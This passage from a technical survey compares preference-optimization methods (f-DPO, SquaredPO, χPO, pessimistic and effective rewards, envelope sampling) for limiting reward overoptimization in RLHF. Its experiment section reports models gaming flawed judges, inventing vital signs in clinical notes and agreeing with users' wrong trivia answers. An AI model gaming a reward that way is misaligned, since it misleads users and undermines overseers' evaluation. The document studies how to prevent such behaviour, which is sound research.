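The derivation works only if the optimal policy never gives a response zero probability. Wang and colleagues ensure this by requiring f′ to be invertible and undefined at z = 0. Pure chi-squared fails because f′(0) = −2. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 0.1, a policy that always gives the preferred one has an implicit reward lead of only 0.1 · [f′(2) − f′(0)] = 0.4, so the loss could never represent a preference stronger than 60%. This is why χPO includes a KL term. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* shows that for smooth functions whose derivative has a limit at zero, the exact condition is that f′(z) falls to minus infinity as z approaches zero, whether or not f is convex.

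Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in diversity, because training with reverse KL tends to narrow the range of a model's responses. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. In the table, accuracy is probably the share of test comparisons that the policy ranks correctly.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Share of word pairs that are distinct |
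|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| Alpha, with α = ½ | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Forward KL gave the most varied responses, but its accuracy was not far above chance. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 comparisons and a standard error of about 3 points. Reverse KL's lead over Jensen–Shannon would then be a single comparison.

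In a second experiment, GPT-2-large wrote film reviews and a sentiment classifier scored them. f-DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same divergence. PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, so there was no gap between proxy and gold reward to exploit. Adding the forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty to PPO's reward also made training unstable, which made PPO a weaker baseline. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 judged f-DPO comparable to PPO or better.

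Wang and colleagues also studied calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They prove that training can raise the calibration error by at most the average of 2√(2 · KL) over prompts. This bound exceeds 1, the largest possible error, once KL passes 0.125 nats, so it is of little use for most trained policies. In their experiments the calibration error grew during training, and a larger β limited the growth. None of these experiments tested whether another divergence prevents overoptimization.

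### A 2026 test with longer training

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions* does test longer training. It notes that DPO-style losses contain only the responses in the preference data, so penalizing those responses alone gives the same loss as penalizing every response. Suppose the penalty covers only those responses, and some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as theirs. The optimal policy then gives each response in the data at most c times its reference probability, where c is the ratio of policy to reference probability that minimizes the penalty function f, provided c is at most 1. For KL, c is 1/e, or 0.37, and for χPO's combined penalty it is 0.57. The paper proposes SquaredPO, with f(z) = ½(log z)², for which c is 1. A minimum at 1 or above is necessary to rule out this kind of likelihood displacement, but the paper doesn't prove that it is sufficient.

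The experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with β = 0.01, and GPT-4 compared the results with the starting model's summaries.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% ± 0.7 | 51.2% ± 0.8 | 51.8% ± 1.0 |
| 2 | 50.6% ± 1.1 | 48.9% ± 1.1 | 45.0% ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 51.0% ± 0.7 | 48.3% ± 1.1 | 34.7% ± 1.3 |

SquaredPO withstood long training best, but DPO stopped after one epoch did just as well. No method improved much on the starting model.

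SquaredPO may also have done less damage because the policy had to change less. To fit a 73% preference at β = 0.01, DPO needs a margin of 100 nats between the two responses. SquaredPO can fit the same preference by keeping the preferred response's probability fixed and cutting the rejected one's to about a thirtieth. The paper doesn't compare the methods at equal KL, so its results can't show whether SquaredPO raises the gold–KL frontier or only moves along it more slowly.

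### Faster rates for a different goal

A KL penalty can also come with a guarantee that depends on single-policy coverage. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies learning from a fixed dataset of responses from the reference policy, each with a noisy reward, and extends the results to comparisons. The goal is to come within ε of the maximum of the regularized objective, E[r(y)] − β · D_f(π ‖ π_ref), where r is the true reward.

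With a KL penalty, the data needed grows in proportion to κ/(βε), where κ measures how poorly the reference policy covers the best policy under the regularized objective. A chi-squared penalty removes the coverage factor, leaving 1/(βε). Halving ε doubles the data needed in both cases. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the KL case cannot avoid a coverage factor in general, although their upper and lower bounds measure coverage differently.

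The KL result uses pessimism. The algorithm fits a reward function, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each response's score, and applies the usual formula for π_opt to the reduced scores. The allowance is large enough that, with high probability, no reduced score exceeds the true reward.

Pessimism helps because the data then need to cover only the optimal policy well. The shortfall is at most 1/β times the average squared reward error under some policy between the optimal one and the learned one. Without pessimism, that policy may favour overrated responses that the data barely cover. If the algorithm never overrates a response, moving from the optimal policy towards the learned one shifts probability away from responses with large errors, so the average squared error is largest under the optimal policy. The chi-squared result needs no pessimism because the penalty already keeps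 both policies close to the reference policy.

These rates are not directly comparable with χPO's guarantee, which concerns the true reward without a penalty. Let G be the average true reward and let π be within ε of the best regularized objective. For any target policy π*,

G(π*) − G(π) ≤ ε + β · D_f(π* ‖ π_ref).

A target policy that draws only from the best tenth of the reference policy's responses has a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the chi-squared guarantee limits the shortfall in true reward to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the KL guarantee limits it to 0.24.

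Setting β to ε/D_f reduces the penalty term to ε. In the chi-squared case, the data requirement then becomes proportional to χ²(π* ‖ π_ref)/ε², so it depends on coverage again, and halving the error takes four times as much data, as it does for χPO. This arithmetic is rough because the theorems require ε to be sufficiently small for a given β. The substitution has another weakness for KL, because κ describes the best regularized policy, whose coverage can get much worse as β shrinks. χPO's guarantee applies to every well-covered target at once.

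Simulations with a few actions and an experiment with handwritten digits agreed with Zhao and colleagues' rates. Poor coverage increased the shortfall under KL but made little difference under chi-squared once the dataset was large enough. These experiments measured the regularized objective too, so they don't show that chi-squared produced better policies.

In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse online training, where the policy collects new comparisons as it learns. For every divergence that meets the condition for f-DPO, they prove that the shortfall can shrink in proportion to 1/T after T comparisons. The bound is tighter for KL plus chi-squared than for KL alone, and looser for forward KL. In a simulation with ten actions, the mixed penalty also had a smaller shortfall than KL. The same caution applies to these results, because they define each penalty's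 shortfall using its own regularized objective. A stronger penalty can make that shortfall smaller simply by bringing the best regularized policy closer to the starting point.

### Correcting the reward for uncertainty

Zhao and colleagues put pessimism in the reward and left the KL penalty unchanged. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula for doing this. They assume that the reward model gives a distribution of possible rewards for each response instead of a single score. An adversary may replace this distribution with a worse one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest total the adversary can reach is the effective reward

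r_eff(y) = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over the possible rewards for y.

Suppose a response has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −1. Its mean reward is 0.8 and its variance is 0.36. With β = 1,

r_eff = −log(0.9 · e^(−1) + 0.1 · e) = −log 0.603 = 0.51.

A response certain to be worth 0.6 would rank higher, despite its lower mean. The next table shows how the result depends on β, alongside an approximation that subtracts variance/(2β) from the mean.

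| β | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | −0.54 | −0.10 |
| 0.05 | −0.88 | −2.80 |

The effective reward approaches the mean as β grows and the worst case, −1, as β shrinks. The variance formula is exact for normally distributed rewards, but here it overestimates the effective reward at β = 1 and falls below the worst possible reward at β = 0.05. The mean and the worst case are therefore limits of a single rule, and the variance formula approximates it. Coste and colleagues tested these three ways of combining an ensemble's scores.

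Substituting r_eff into the formula for π_opt gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (Z · E[exp(−r/β)]).

In an ensemble of five, a single low score limits how much a response's probability can grow. The average of exp(−r/β) over the five scores is at least a fifth of exp(−r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest score. Before rescaling by Z, the probability can therefore grow by at most a factor of 5 · exp(r_min/β).

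The formula ties pessimism to the KL coefficient, so weakening the KL penalty also makes the reward more pessimistic. At β = 0.01, a value that Coste and colleagues used in PPO, the formula would multiply the variance by 50. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the pessimism and KL coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. They also show that a literal Bayesian treatment reverses the signs and gives β · log E[exp(r/β)], which rewards uncertainty. For the response above, this expression would equal 0.91 at β = 1.

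The paper contains no experiments, and its formula depends on well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. With five reward models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%, even when the rewards are normally distributed.

PEPO, the ensemble method from Barla and colleagues, also keeps KL. Its final policy is the exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective whose reward is the lowest adjusted implicit reward from any policy in the ensemble.

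### Choosing which responses to label

Being cautious about uncertain responses doesn't show which ones are bad. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of expert labels to correct an automatic judge before training against it with a KL penalty. Labelling ordinary responses from the reference policy usually misses the judge's errors on rare ones, so the paper's method, envelope sampling, selects responses that training might make common.

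The envelope starts with a set of plausible reward functions close to the judge's scores. Each has its own optimal policy under the KL penalty. The envelope gives every response the highest probability that any of these policies assigns it, then rescales these values to sum to one. If two of the policies assign three responses probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the maxima are (0.8, 0.1, 0.8). They sum to 1.7, so the responses get about 47%, 6% and 47% of the labels.

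The corrected judge's shortfall on the regularized objective is at most

(1/(2β)) · (coverage factor) · (variance of the remaining error on the labelled distribution).

The coverage factor is the largest ratio between a response's probability under any plausible policy and its probability of being chosen for labelling. It is 1.7 for the envelope in this example, compared with 8 for labelling only the first policy's responses. No labelling distribution has a lower factor than 1.7, because it would have to give each response more than that response's maximum probability under the plausible policies divided by 1.7, and those values already sum to one. The envelope is therefore minimax, meaning that it minimizes the worst-case coverage factor. This doesn't guarantee that the correction will be accurate, and Dandapanthula and colleagues say that developers typically can't verify the assumption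 that the true reward is close to the judge's.

In practice, developers first train a policy against the uncorrected judge, sample from it, and accept less common responses more often. The experts therefore see the responses that a flawed judge would encourage.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded completeness, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs. Another model, standing in for a physician, labelled eight notes, and the researchers used these labelled notes to revise the judge's instructions. The results below are averages over three seeds after 128 DPO updates.

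| Training | Notes with at least three invented vital signs | Reference quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on ordinary responses | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage but raised quality by only 0.007 over the untrained model. Stopping the other run before its quality fell could also have avoided much of the damage.

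A second experiment used trivia questions in which the user believed a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The original model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the judge raised this to 37.7%. The error rate stayed above 33% with 256 labels on ordinary responses but fell to 2.1% with the same number of envelope labels. Each question had only two possible answers, and Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the optimal policy exactly. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the labels but doesn't show how well the method works with ordinary training on long responses.

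### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-DPO | A suitable f | None against overoptimization | Film reviews and chat |
| SquaredPO | A suitable f | Meets a necessary condition for avoiding displacement | Summaries and chat |
| χPO | Reference policy wrote the data; bounded implicit rewards | True reward close to that of any well-covered policy | Summaries and chat |
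| DPO with a supervised term | Suitable baseline data; convex set of rewards | Depends on single-policy coverage | Summaries and chat |
| KL with a pessimistic reward | Reference policy wrote the data; true reward is in the model class | Near-optimal regularized objective if its best policy is well covered | Small simulations and digit images |
| PEPO | Finite lists of prompts and responses | Depends on single-policy coverage, with an unknown data source | Models with 7 to 34 billion parameters |
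| Effective reward | Calibrated distribution of rewards | Exact worst case for a KL-limited adversary | None |
| Envelope sampling | True and corrected rewards are close to the judge's | Smallest worst-case coverage factor | Clinical notes and trivia |

Envelope sampling is the only proposal here that collects new information about the responses training is likely to favour. The others must tell good responses from bad ones using existing data, so the more cautious ones also hold back good responses that the data cover poorly. Expert labels can correct the judge on good and bad responses alike, but they cost money, and envelope sampling requires first training a policy against the flawed judge.
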